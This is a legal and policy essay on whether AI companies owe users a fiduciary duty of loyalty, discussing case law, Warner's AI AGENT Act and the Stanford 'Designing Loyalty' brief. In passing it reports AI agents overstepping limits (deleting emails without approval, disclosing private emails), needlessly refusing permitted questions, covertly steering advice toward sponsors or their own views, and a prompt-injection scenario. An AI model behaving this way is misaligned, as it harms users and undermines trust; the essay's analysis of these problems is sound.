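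Real chatbots are also marketed less neutrally than the invented one. *OpenAI asks a judge to toss an amended ChatGPT privacy suit* (Drecksler, 2026) describes how the plaintiff, Amargo Couture, quotes an OpenAI report that calls ChatGPT a "healthcare ally" and says 40 million people a day consult it. She alleges that OpenAI encourages users to tell the chatbot things they would otherwise tell only a doctor or a close friend. OpenAI replies that it tells users in its policies that prompts on any subject may go to vendors and service providers. Couture is suing over privacy, but a judge applying Marks's test would have to weigh the same marketing against the same kind of small print.

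A coding tool could raise a loyalty problem without any emotional intimacy, if the user delegates enough to it. The engineer is an expert, confides nothing and can check the work, which makes the tool look like an ordinary product. But suppose she tells it to set up a database, and it signs her up with a hosting service that pays the tool's maker a commission. She has delegated the choice and may never see the alternatives. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks an AI agent for an item costing less than $500. The agent finds the item at $450 and $425 and chooses the $450 one because the company behind the agent has a deal with the seller. A human agent who did this would violate the duty of loyalty.

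### Does the user need to be in control?

In the Stanford policy brief *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) doubt that the common law will impose a duty of loyalty on developers and deployers, because an agency relationship requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. The layering that Cheong and colleagues describe supports this view, since users can't observe or change most of what shapes an AI agent's behaviour, and no single company fits the role of legal agent.

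This is a strong objection to using agency law, but agency is only one kind of fiduciary relationship. A child beneficiary doesn't control the trustee, and a patient under anaesthetic doesn't control the surgeon. Courts impose duties on trustees partly because beneficiaries can't direct them. Marks relies on trust and vulnerability, and users are more vulnerable when they can't inspect or correct the system.

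Because control is divided, it is still hard to decide who should pay. Marks places the duty on the deployer. A travel firm that licenses a model can't retrain it, but it can choose the instructions it gives the model and refuse commissions from hotels, so it seems fair to require the firm to be loyal in those choices. It seems less fair to make the firm pay for a bias that the developer introduced during training and kept secret.

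### What courts have decided so far

No widely reported decision has upheld or rejected a user's claim that an AI provider breached a fiduciary duty, though a trial court may have ruled on one with little notice. Judge Jed Rakoff, of the federal court in Manhattan, touched on the question in *United States v. Heppner* (2026). Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, had used Claude to prepare reports on his defence strategy. FBI agents seized about 31 documents recording the exchanges, and he argued that attorney-client privilege protected them.

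Rakoff ruled that privilege didn't apply. Claude isn't a lawyer, and he reasoned that the recognised privileges require a trusting human relationship, such as one with a licensed professional who owes fiduciary duties. He said no such relationship "exists, or could exist" between a user and a platform such as Claude.

That sentence is unhelpful to Marks, but its scope is limited because Anthropic wasn't a party and nobody accused it of disloyalty. Privilege and fiduciary duty also don't always go together. An investment adviser is a fiduciary, yet no general privilege covers what clients tell their advisers.

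Rakoff's reasoning about confidentiality may matter more. Anthropic told users in its privacy policy that it collected their inputs and Claude's outputs, used them for training and might disclose them to third parties. Rakoff concluded that Heppner couldn't reasonably have expected confidentiality. He also noted that when prosecutors asked Claude whether it could give legal advice, it answered that it wasn't a lawyer. A judge who took the same approach in a fiduciary case would give company policies and disclaimers much more weight than Marks thinks they deserve.

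Other plaintiffs have described adviser-like behaviour but relied on different legal claims. Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* covers a woman who says ChatGPT gave her faulty confidentiality agreements. She alleges that its first-person style made it appear to have "human-like authority" and led customers to rely on it, which is similar to Erickson's argument about design. Her claims include misrepresentation, failure to warn, breach of contract and violations of consumer protection law.

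Some suits invoke the rules that govern professionals. In March 2026 the insurer Nippon Life sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged a woman to try to reopen a case she had settled. Bloomberg Law's *Insurer Claims ChatGPT Goaded Woman to Try to Reopen Suit* (2026) lists unlicensed practice of law among the claims. Nippon was her opponent, not the chatbot's user, so a duty of loyalty to users would not have helped it. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another suit, in which a plaintiff alleges that ChatGPT violated California law by advising a man on treatment for his mental health.

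Lawyers for people who have suffered serious harm have often brought product liability claims. The organisation Tech Justice Law represents a man who blames ChatGPT's "manipulative, humanlike design" for his psychological break, and it lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, negligence and unfair competition. The *Garcia* complaint alleged that Character.AI had a special relationship with its under-age customers, but it compared the resulting duty to the one a business owes visitors to its premises, which is a duty of care and not of loyalty.

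These choices don't show that a fiduciary claim would fail. A person with a serious injury can bring claims about design and warnings, so they have little reason to begin by proving a new kind of relationship. A better test of the theory would be a suit by someone who lost little but could show that an AI company had profited by betraying them. That person may never discover the betrayal, or may not think it worth suing over.

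### Automated investment advisers

Companies already owe a duty of loyalty for advice that software gives in one field, investing. Customers of an automated investment adviser, or "robo-adviser", answer questions about their age, income and tolerance for risk, and the software chooses and adjusts a portfolio for them. The firms typically register with the SEC under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940. SEC staff confirmed in 2017 that registered robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers.

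The SEC has also enforced the Act against such firms. In 2022 three Schwab companies agreed to pay $187 million to settle charges over a robo-adviser that Schwab had advertised as free of advisory fees. The software held part of each client's money in cash. Schwab's bank lent the cash out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid the clients. According to the SEC, Schwab hadn't told clients that its own analysis showed the arrangement would make them less money under most market conditions. Schwab neither admitted nor denied the findings. The SEC's complaint was about an undisclosed conflict of interest, so the software didn't have to malfunction for the SEC to bring the case.

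Robo-advisers show that a company can owe loyalty to a large number of customers whom no employee advises personally. But they give only investment advice, and the Investment Advisers Act limits who counts as an adviser. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover newsletters offering the same impersonal advice to every reader. When a general assistant answers a question about someone's retirement savings, its advice is more personal than a newsletter's, but the assistant's developer may deny that it is in the business of giving investment advice.

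*The Fiduciary in the Machine* (2026), an essay from the law firm ZwillGen, identifies another limit. A firm that deploys AI, such as a wealth management platform, currently owes fiduciary duties to its clients, but the AI's developer doesn't. Human supervision may not add much protection, because one adviser might nominally supervise 10,000 AI-managed accounts and be unable to exercise real judgement over any particular decision.

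ZwillGen suggests that courts might already be able to treat some AI companies as fiduciaries under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), the federal law on workplace pensions. A service provider becomes a fiduciary under ERISA to the extent that it has discretionary control over a pension plan's assets or gives investment advice for a fee. If an AI system had the power to make decisions about a plan's money, its developer could be a fiduciary without a contract with the savers. Like Marks's test, the ERISA test depends on what a company does, not on its professional title. But Congress wrote the ERISA test, so a judge who applies it doesn't have to justify extending fiduciary duties to a new kind of business.

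## What would a statute imposing loyalty require?

Congress could write a duty of loyalty for AI companies into a statute, so that judges wouldn't have to extend fiduciary law to them. Two proposals from the summer of 2026 show what such a statute might contain: *Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief that Ella Genasci Smith, Victor Wu and Jennifer King published in August, and the AI AGENT Act, a bill by Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia. Both are about AI agents and would do little about an assistant that only answers questions.

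### The Stanford proposal

The mildest rule would make companies disclose their conflicts of interest. Genasci Smith and colleagues think disclosure is useful but inadequate. It works only if consumers have the time and skill to evaluate what a company tells them, and have an alternative if they dislike it. AI agents make this harder. Someone booking a hotel on a website can at least see the other hotels on the page, but if they delegate the booking to an agent, they may never see the hotels it rejected, and may also have let it accept the website's terms.

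The brief therefore recommends a duty of loyalty for both developers and deployers. It describes the common law as unlikely to impose one, so it uses agency law as a template and asks Congress or regulators to create the duty. A company would owe the duty only for an agent "under its control". A developer that licensed its model to a travel firm could argue that the firm controlled the agent, so a statute would need to define control.

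The duty would include at least four obligations:

- Companies must disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent's decisions, such as referral fees and revenue-sharing deals.
- They must not steer users towards their own or their partners' products in ways that materially undermine the users' interests.
- They may use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use, such as advertising or model training.
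- They must get the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

The first obligation builds on the Federal Trade Commission's endorsement guidelines, which call for disclosing connections that might affect a recommendation's credibility. The second follows the European Union's Digital Markets Act, which prohibits designated platforms from favouring their own products. The word "materially" gives companies some leeway. An agent that books an affiliated hotel when cheaper and better-reviewed ones are available would clearly breach the obligation. But if the affiliated hotel is just as good and costs the same, the company could apparently keep its commission if it disclosed the relationship, whereas an ordinary fiduciary would need the client's informed consent.

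The rule on data is closer to traditional fiduciary law. A lawyer who trades shares using a client's information breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing. Similarly, a company that runs a shopping agent couldn't study its users' purchases to learn about its competitors. Genasci Smith and colleagues also worry that an agent could combine data from several accounts to infer, for example, that a user is in financial distress or cognitive decline. The fourth obligation is deliberately limited to a few kinds of action, because an agent that had to ask permission for everything would save users little time.

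The brief keeps the duty narrow by borrowing ERISA's rule that a company is a fiduciary only "to the extent" that it performs certain functions. A company would owe loyalty only when its agent acted within authority that a user had delegated. If a user asked an assistant to compare three index funds and then told it to buy one, the company would owe him loyalty in the purchase, but it could argue that he had delegated nothing when he asked for the comparison. ERISA also covers paid investment advice, so Congress could close this gap by copying that part of the law too.

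Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with healthcare and finance, where companies already manage duties to both clients and shareholders. They don't expect lawsuits to be enough, even if the statute allowed them, because users can't see most of the ways an assistant steers them and usually lose little from it. They also want companies to report serious incidents, including unauthorised actions and financial damage, to the Federal Trade Commission.

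### Warner's bill

Warner first published his bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, on June 29 as a draft for public comment. U.S. Senate records show that he introduced it on July 21 as S. 5051, with no other sponsor listed, and that it went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The Stanford brief still calls it a discussion draft, which was out of date by August. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The clauses quoted below are from the June draft, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine lists the same main duties in its analysis of the introduced bill.

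The bill is largely about competition. It would give users of any online platform with more than 50 million American customers the right to appoint an AI agent, which the draft calls a "custodial user agent", to shop, post and change settings for them. The platform would have to give the agent access on the same terms as the user. In *Warner Unveils Discussion Draft of Legislation to Create Innovative Market for Secure* (2026), Senator Mark Warner's office warned that dominant platforms could otherwise disadvantage rival agents and steer people towards their own. Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, traces the idea to the Carterfone decision of 1968, which let Americans attach their own devices to the telephone network. In *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), she also connects the bill's duties to Balkin and Zittrain's information fiduciaries.

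The duties are a condition of that access. Senator Mark Warner's office (2026) wrote in a one-page summary that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". The draft itself never uses the word "fiduciary", so a court would have to rely on the specific duties in section 3(g) and couldn't assume that Congress had adopted the rest of fiduciary law.

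### The duties in section 3(g)

Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who tells an agent to "book a good hotel in New York". Suppose the user is visiting her sister, the agent books through a large travel site, and the company behind the agent earns commission from some of the hotels.

The clause closest to a duty of loyalty forbids the agent to manage the user's affairs in a way that "will benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user". A violation therefore requires both a benefit to the agent and a detriment to the user. If the agent, to earn a commission, chooses a hotel that costs $40 more than an equally good one, the user plainly suffers a detriment, but she probably doesn't if the two hotels cost the same. Traditional agency law is stricter, since it forbids a kickback even when the price is the same.

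The next clause forbids "any reasonably foreseeable harm to the user", regardless of who benefits. It would cover the extra $40 if overpaying counts as harm, a word the draft doesn't define. But people often ask for things that may harm them. If the woman tells the agent to post a furious message about her boss, she could foreseeably lose her job.

The agent must also follow her directions and meet her "reasonable expectations". If she had set a limit of $250, booking a $300 room would breach her directions. If she asked only for a good hotel, a court would have to decide what she could reasonably expect, and a $900 suite would probably be too much. Genasci Smith and colleagues recount a real case from February 2026, in which a security researcher at Meta told OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval. She reported that it deleted emails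 from her inbox anyway.

Posting the furious message would cause foreseeable harm and so violate one of the last two clauses. Refusing would disregard her directions, but it wouldn't violate the other clause, because both clauses restrict only how the agent manages her accounts, and an agent that refuses to post isn't managing anything. The company's safest course is therefore to build an agent that refuses risky requests, even when the user understands the risk. An exception for risks that users knowingly accept would fix this.

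Under the data rules, the agent must reasonably safeguard the woman's information and may use it only as needed for the booking. The company can't use, share or keep the information for advertising, behavioural profiling, sale or "any other secondary commercial purpose". Training a new model on her bookings would probably violate this rule, but the Stanford proposal would allow it with her informed consent.

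The *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Mark Warner's office suggests that providers could sell contextual advertisements, which don't depend on tracking people, and might even earn money from affiliate links if they don't put their own interests first. The text of the draft bill is stricter. Showing the woman an advertisement for a New York hotel because she has just asked for a hotel there arguably uses her data for advertising. If Warner wants to allow such advertisements, the bill should explicitly permit them.

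Under the draft, the agent also has a duty of care, based on what an "ordinarily prudent person" would do in a similar position. This would cover a mistake that benefits nobody, such as a booking for the wrong weekend. The standard resembles the objective one Ayres and Balkin proposed for software.

The agent must keep real-time records of its actions and show them to the user on request, except records the user has told it to delete. It may transfer its authority to another company or AI system only with the user's express, specific and revocable authorisation, and the recipient must accept the same duties. So if the hotel agent hands the payment to a second company's agent, the woman keeps her protection. This clause might also apply to a travel firm whose agent runs on a model hosted by the model's developer, since that model is an AI system "operated by another entity". The firm would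 then need her authorisation to use the model, and the developer would owe her the same duties. It isn't clear that Warner intended this.

Finally, users can't waive any of these duties, by contract or by "any form of user consent". This is stricter than the SEC's rule for investment advisers, which allows informed consent. The bill is therefore stricter than fiduciary law about conflicts that leave users worse off, though more lenient about conflicts that don't. Users wouldn't have to read terms of service to protect themselves, but they also couldn't choose a free agent that openly favoured its sponsors to their disadvantage.

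The draft omits two of the Stanford obligations: a general duty to disclose commercial relationships and a requirement that an agent ask before taking high-stakes actions. The FTC could set special terms where money, privacy or safety is at risk, and might use them to require consent.

### Software that owes duties

Read literally, the draft's most important clause, the ban on self-dealing, would never apply. The draft defines a custodial user agent as software, and software can't benefit from a commission. The money goes to the company, which the draft calls the "custodial user agent provider".

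A court would probably avoid that result. The draft elsewhere allows a "custodial user agent" to file a complaint with the FTC, which suggests that the term sometimes means the company. The summary from Warner's office also refers to an agent putting a consumer's interests below "its own". But a company's lawyers could reply that the draft defines the provider separately and names it in other clauses, such as the one allowing providers to charge fees. It would be easy to add "or its provider" to the ban. The ban should also cover affiliates, since the company could otherwise direct the benefit to a sister firm.

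Providers have a weaker duty to take "reasonable measures" to make their agents comply. An agent's violations count against its provider when they form a "pattern or practice". A company that programmed its agent to chase commissions would surely fail to take reasonable measures, while one that made an isolated mistake might not. But the section on deregistration seems to let the FTC remove a provider whose agent "has violated" a duty even once. Warner's office says this power is for repeat violations, so the text should include that limit.

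The definition also requires that the agent interact with the platform in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner". Because these requirements are in the definition and not among the duties, a company could argue that a secretive agent isn't a custodial user agent and so owes none of the duties. This matters because agents don't always need a platform's cooperation. As Davis Wright Tremaine notes, the bill assumes that agents will enter through a separate interface and doesn't address agents that take over the user's browser and act as the user. The bill should apply the duties to any agent that acts for a consumer, and make transparency one of them.

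The bill doesn't cover ordinary conversation. If the woman asks an assistant which hotel is best and then books it herself, the assistant has only given advice, which the company can slant without breaching section 3(g). The duties also wouldn't help the widow who talks to a chatbot every night, or an agent's user who shops on a small website. A chatbot with more than 50 million American customers might count as a large platform, because the draft includes AI services among online providers. Its owner might then have to give rival agents access to the chatbot while owing users no loyalty in what the chatbot tells them.

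### Registration and enforcement

A provider would have to register with the FTC before its agent could use a platform's interface. The FTC could let companies register by attesting to their own compliance, and it or a recognised certification body would evaluate each registration within 180 days. The draft doesn't clearly require the agent to stay offline during the evaluation. It also treats people who run agents for themselves as providers, so a hobbyist running an open-source agent on a home computer would have to register and would owe himself a provider's duties.

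Certification would create a presumption that the agent complied with its duties, which the FTC could rebut with evidence. To keep certifiers independent, the draft excludes any body that gets most of its revenue from a single provider or platform. This safeguard would be weak, because a certifier could still qualify if it got all its revenue from five providers, and each of them could switch to a more lenient certifier.

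The FTC would enforce the Act as it enforces its rules against unfair or deceptive practices. In setting fines, it would treat each affected user as a separate violation, so a biased hotel ranking that affected 100,000 people would count as 100,000 violations. This addresses the problem of small losses well, but the draft doesn't add a disgorgement remedy or give users a share of the fines.

Users could complain to the FTC, but nothing in the draft lets them sue. American courts rarely infer a right to sue that Congress didn't write into a statute. The omission looks deliberate, because another bill in Warner's package would let people sue when someone uses their likeness in AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation, Workers* (2026), a press release from his office. The AI LEAD Act, a separate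 bill on product liability for AI, also provides for private suits.

Unlike Balkin and Zittrain's grand bargain, the draft overrides state law only where that law is inconsistent with the Act. The woman could still sue for fraud or negligence, or try to persuade a state court that the company was her fiduciary. A state could probably also pass its own statute letting users sue over disloyal agents, since that would reinforce the federal duties.

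Federal enforcement would therefore depend entirely on the FTC. Goodman points out that in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court upheld the President's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. She thinks the bill may rely on the FTC being more independent than it now is, especially in registration. An administration could delay registering companies it disliked or ignore complaints about companies it favoured. Private suits would reduce the second danger, but users would still struggle to discover that an agent had betrayed them.

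Davis Wright Tremaine's main complaint is that the bill doesn't settle who bears a loss. If the agent books the $900 suite by mistake, it isn't clear whether the booking binds the woman, or whether she, the hotel, the travel site or the provider should pay. The same question arises if a dishonest hotel hides instructions in its web page to trick the agent into booking, an attack known as prompt injection. The draft asks a group of federal agencies to develop proposals on fraud, misuse and mistakes by agents, but only to prevent harm to businesses and the government. According to DLA Piper's *Senator Warner's discussion draft on securing AI agents* (2026), the draft's release let companies and the public comment before the bill was introduced, but Davis Wright Tremaine found these questions still open in the introduced bill.

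### Could anyone verify an agent's loyalty?

Goodman's most serious objection is technical. She reads the bill as requiring reliable records of what an agent did and why, and argues that such records aren't available. A model's written reasoning isn't a dependable account of what caused its decision, and when several agents work together, investigators may be unable to trace a bad result to any one of them. Cheong and colleagues similarly questioned whether AI agents can report honestly on themselves.

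The draft requires less than Goodman suggests. It calls for records of "actions taken", and a company can log which pages its agent opened and what it paid without knowing why the agent did either. However, such a log may not be enough to prove disloyalty. It would show that the agent booked the $290 hotel, but perhaps not that it had considered one at $250 or that a commission had affected the choice.

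Investigators don't always need the agent's reasons, however. The FTC could give an agent the same request a thousand times, with and without the commission, and compare the bookings. A large difference would be good evidence of steering, even if nobody could explain a particular choice. The FTC would need access to the agent and the provider's commercial contracts, so the statute should guarantee both.

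The bill directs the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to find or develop technical standards for identifying agents, revoking their authority and keeping auditable records. Genasci Smith and colleagues explain that an agent now typically uses its owner's login details, so a bank or shop can't tell it apart from the owner or see the limits of its authority. But they found nothing in the draft bill that requires providers to adopt NIST's standards, and they propose making compliance a condition of registration.

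Goodman accepts that the law can come before the technology if government can push companies to develop it. Better records wouldn't solve the other problem she raises, that an agent has to work out what its user wants. People choosing a hotel care about price and comfort, but perhaps also about status or how the hotel treats its staff, and they may not mention any of this. If the agent picks an expensive hotel that pays commission, the company can say that the agent misjudged the user's taste. Repeated tests could expose a consistent bias towards hotels that pay, but they couldn't establish which hotel was best for a user who had asked only for a good one.

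## Can a general-purpose assistant owe loyalty at all?

A more basic objection to the fiduciary model is that a general-purpose assistant can't owe loyalty. A trustee manages a known fund for known people, whereas an assistant may write a birthday poem, explain a tax deduction and comment on a rash within ten minutes. The trustee also makes the decisions herself, while an assistant's answers depend on the developer's training, the deployer's instructions and the user's requests. The assistant may lack information about what would be best for the user, and its safety rules sometimes make it refuse to help. If loyalty means always putting one person's interests first, no assistant on the market is loyal, and building a loyal one would be dangerous.

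Cheong and colleagues make the most thorough case for this view. They accept that AI agents resemble human agents more closely than Facebook did, because users now hand over whole outcomes and not just clicks. But they conclude that AI agents can't fulfil any of four duties from agency law (loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience). Their argument combines several problems that need different answers, and some of the problems matter only if the duty is very demanding.

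### One assistant, many jobs

Fiduciary duties are normally limited to a particular matter. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the Restatement's rule that a legal agent must be loyal "in all matters connected with the agency relationship". A broker selling your house owes you loyalty in the sale, but she can bid against you for a painting at an auction.

People who open ChatGPT don't agree on a subject beforehand, and their legal position can change from one request to the next. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier draft of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, gives examples. Someone who uses ChatGPT to look for cheap flights has no agency relationship with anyone, because the software does nothing that affects a third party. Someone who books through Alaska Airlines' own AI agent is at best a third party, like a customer dealing with the airline's staff. But a novelist might have an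 agency relationship with LitAI, a hypothetical literary agency that uses AI agents to pitch the novelist's book to publishers.

These examples also suggest limiting the company's duty to what it has undertaken to do in each task, as ERISA and the Stanford brief already do. This avoids having to decide whether OpenAI is a trustee for everyone who uses ChatGPT. A duty of loyalty would hardly apply when a user asks for a birthday poem. If the same user tells the assistant to book a hotel, the company would owe the user loyalty in making the booking.

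Professionals with broad practices show that a wide range of tasks doesn't alone rule out a duty of loyalty. A family doctor may deal with a rash, insomnia and a sick note in one appointment, but she can't take a secret payment from a drug company over any of them. A small-town lawyer who handles wills, house sales and divorces owes clients loyalty in all three.

The comparison works less well for the duty of care. A family doctor stays within medicine and refers patients to a specialist when a case is beyond her. Courts can judge her work because, as Cheong and colleagues explain, licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes have established what a competent doctor does. No comparable profession has set standards for AI agents. Developers use benchmarks to rank models, but a judge can't tell from a benchmark score how good an assistant's tax advice ought to be. Unlike the rule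 against secret payments, the standard of competence would also have to change with every question.

A company can also define its assistant's purpose by how it presents the assistant. Marks and Erickson both rely on this. A company that calls its chatbot a therapist can hardly argue that the chatbot has no defined role. But the makers of the most popular assistants are careful about what they promise. Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none of the companies accepted a duty of loyalty. They generally left users to bear the risk of relying on the answers, and paying for a premium version didn't change that. Google tells its users in capital letters not to rely on its services for medical, legal or financial advice. A test based only on self-presentation would favor companies that are this cautious,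 even when users rely on the assistant anyway, so it would be easier to avoid than a test based on the delegated task.

Greenwood proposes that companies accept limited duties by contract, noting that makers of legal software already do so. In *United States v. Kovel* (1961), a federal appeals court extended attorney-client privilege to non-lawyers whose help a lawyer needs to advise a client. Software companies that want law firms as customers therefore often agree to act as the firm's confidential agent, with limits on how they use its data. This is good evidence that a technology company can accept narrow duties and stay in business. But a person signing up for a chatbot can't insist on such terms the way a law firm can.

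Serving many purposes also causes a technical problem. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026) describes how traits that make a model a good general helper, such as openness and eagerness to agree, make it easy to exploit when it negotiates for someone. A company that offered one model for both jobs would have to make it behave differently in each.

### Who controls the assistant?

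Cheong and colleagues argue that the developer, the deployer and even a web page with hidden commands can interfere directly with an AI agent's reasoning, whereas someone who wants to corrupt a human agent has to persuade or bribe him. An AI agent also can't reliably verify who its user is. They cite a case in which AI agents disclosed 124 emails, containing Social Security numbers, bank details and medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent.

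Some of this divided control is deliberate. *AI Agents and the Law* describes the "chain of command" in OpenAI's Model Spec, a 2025 document on how its models should behave. The platform's instructions come first, then the developer's, then the user's. In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant declines to give information about a competitor's product and offers similar products from the seller it represents. This isn't disloyal, because customers don't expect a shop's assistant to work for them, but it would be if the company had offered the assistant as the customer's personal shopper. The ranking lets a company breach a duty without the user noticing, though it isn't a breach in itself.

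Models differ greatly in how consistently they rank a deployer's instructions above a user's. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) reports tests in which the system prompt, where a deployer normally puts its instructions, contradicted the user's message. With no contradiction, every model followed its instructions at least 94% of the time. When the two conflicted, the system prompt prevailed in only 10% of cases with one model and in 96% with another. A model that often disregards the system prompt isn't necessarily loyal to the user, since it might also ignore a deployer's rule against revealing other customers' data. But a company that promised loyalty would have to test the particular model it used.

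The usual tests of whether a model obeys this ranking have little to do with loyalty to the user. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) counts a model as successful when it keeps to the deployer's rules despite a user's attempts to change them. That is sensible if the rule protects children, but less so if it hides a commission. Another part of the benchmark comes closer to testing loyalty, because it measures whether commands hidden in a tool's output can divert the model from the user's task.

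Deployers can also change a model's advice without ordering anything improper. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) reports 3,600 trials in which eight models were given ambiguous signs of possible safety violations at a business. In some trials, the models were also told to maximise profitability, with no mention of playing down risks. This instruction made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board. The scenarios weren't about consumers, but the results suggest that a rule against explicitly disloyal instructions would be too narrow. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of consumer advice by Wu and others, in which most of 23 models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and concealed the sponsorship.

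The law's usual incentives don't work on software, which has no money to lose. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver, who argues that engineering some self-interest into the software would create the conflicts that agency law tries to solve.

This is a good reason not to treat the software as a fiduciary, but a much weaker reason to excuse the company, which does care about money. *Agents Aren't Agents* itself describes the party that deploys an AI system as the legal agent. In the literary example, it concludes that the only plausible arrangement is for LitAI to take full responsibility for what its AI agents do.

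Human fiduciaries also answer to more than one person. A lawyer follows her firm's policies and her regulator's rules as well as her client's instructions, but the firm still can't tell her to secretly favour its other clients. The Restatement allows a legal agent to serve several principals if they all give informed consent. Legislators can also divide duties among companies. Cheong and colleagues point to the Investment Advisers Act, which coordinates the responsibilities of advisers, brokers and custodians, and to a California statute that bars talent agencies from sharing fees with employers. Similarly, a travel firm could be responsible for its instructions and commissions, while the model's developer could be responsible for any favouritism it had trained into the model.

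The remaining problem is proving which company was responsible. Cheong and colleagues suggest shifting the burden of proof to defendants who control the evidence. Without a rule like this, the user would often lose.

### What is best for the user?

Instructions rarely specify everything a user wants. Kolt discusses a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months, without saying which website to use, what to sell or how to market it. The Restatement requires a legal agent to reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests training AI agents to be uncertain about their users' goals so that they ask more often, but notes that asking can make delegation less worthwhile. Kolt also observes that making software behave loyally is, on some level, the problem of AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue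 the goals and values people want them to.

An assistant that guesses can become paternalistic even if no company profits from it. In *Advising or Convincing?* (2026), researchers gave six models questions that have no correct answer, such as whether governments should cancel student debt. They first forced each model to pick a side. When asked to argue for a particular side, the models argued for either about equally well. But when a user was leaning one way and wanted help thinking the question through, the models covertly steered the advice towards their own opinions.

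*AI Agents and the Law* describes an AI agent that finds two sellers of the same phonograph and chooses the more expensive one, because that seller has promised to oppose animal cruelty and the developer trained the model to value this. Some users would be pleased and others would resent paying more. Riedl and Desai regard the choice as a failure of loyalty, which they describe as maximising the benefit to the principal above all else. A company couldn't meet that standard without knowing how much each user cares about animals.

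A narrower duty avoids most of the difficulty. Kolt quotes Deborah DeMott, the law professor who was Reporter for the Restatement (Third) of Agency, as writing that a legal agent may not exploit gaps or ambiguities in the principal's instructions to benefit itself or a third party without consent. This rule restricts what may influence a choice but doesn't require the best choice. The Restatement's more specific prohibitions work the same way. A legal agent may not take a material benefit from a transaction made for the principal, help the other side, compete with the principal, or use the principal's property or secrets for other purposes.

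A company could obey these rules without knowing whether a user prefers boutique hotels. It could refuse hotel commissions, or get the user's informed consent to them, and keep booking data away from its advertising business. If its assistant then picked a hotel the user disliked, the company might have built a bad product, but it wouldn't have been disloyal to the user.

The narrow duty would not cover the covert steering found in *Advising or Convincing?* unless the steering also served the company or someone paying it. Kolt mentions a stricter option, which would presume an AI agent disloyal unless it could explain how its actions promoted the user's interests. But that would bring back the question of what those interests are. The agent could also offer a plausible excuse, because models' explanations of their own decisions are unreliable. Evidence that the ranking did not take commissions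 into account would be more useful than the model's explanation of why it recommended the hotel.

### When an assistant refuses

An assistant should refuse to help a user poison a neighbour, which puts the neighbour's interests above the user's. Cheong and colleagues warn that an AI agent with undivided loyalty to one person could become an "AI henchman" that ignored its provider's safeguards.

Human agents don't owe that kind of loyalty either. As Cheong and colleagues acknowledge, the Restatement requires a legal agent to follow only lawful instructions. An agent who declines an instruction must tell the principal. *AI Agents and the Law* likewise recommends training AI agents to be loyal except where their actions would break the law. An assistant therefore would not breach any duty by refusing to help a poisoner.

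Refusals of lawful requests are harder to judge. An assistant might decline to write a harsh letter to a landlord or to explain how two drugs interact. Some of these refusals protect the user or other people, and some mainly protect the company from embarrassment. A lawyer can usually turn down work she dislikes, provided she says so and the client has time to go elsewhere, but she can't accept the work and deliberately do it badly. The same rule would suit an AI company. Its assistant could refuse openly, but the company couldn't have it give a weakened answer while appearing to help, or use safety as a pretext for a commercial decision.

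An answer that quietly favours the assistant's maker is more worrying than a refusal, because the user doesn't know to look elsewhere. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) compares how favourably models from different companies treated news stories about each of those companies. Some systems played down controversies about their own makers. Someone using such a system to decide whether to trust its maker would get a slanted answer with no sign that anything was missing.

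### Can anyone test for loyalty?

A duty of loyalty would be easier to enforce if engineers could turn it into behaviour they could test. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with the Consumer Reports Innovation Lab to build AI agents that are "loyal by design". The project commissioned Greenwood's report, which turns loyalty into contract terms and tests a model against them.

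Greenwood wrote a contract listing an AI agent's duties and a file of what the user had authorised, such as purchases of up to $200 from approved sellers. He gave both as instructions to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and ran it through 47 scenarios in April 2026. The model did almost perfectly on rules that a program could check. It passed the test for letting users confirm or correct a transaction in all 47 scenarios, although some involved no transaction. In the three scenarios involving a legal requirement, it gave the law priority, for example by applying a 60-day refund period required by state law instead of a shop's 30-day policy.

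A second model then judged whether each response was what a loyal agent should have done, and it passed the responses in all seven business scenarios and 33 of the 40 consumer ones. Greenwood attributes all seven failures to needless refusals. When the user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, GPT-4o mini replied that the question was outside its authorisation. It also refused to recommend a restaurant. The authorisation file limited only what the model could buy, but the model treated it as a limit on everything. One of the seven failures is debatable, because the model declined to generate a credit report on a named man for a bank, and many people would think that was right.

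The report is much weaker evidence about conflicts of interest. Only three of the 47 scenarios really tested for one. The model passed all three, but in at least one it recommended televisions without clearly disclosing the affiliate relationships it was supposed to reveal. Greenwood also didn't test whether the model would stay loyal under pressure.

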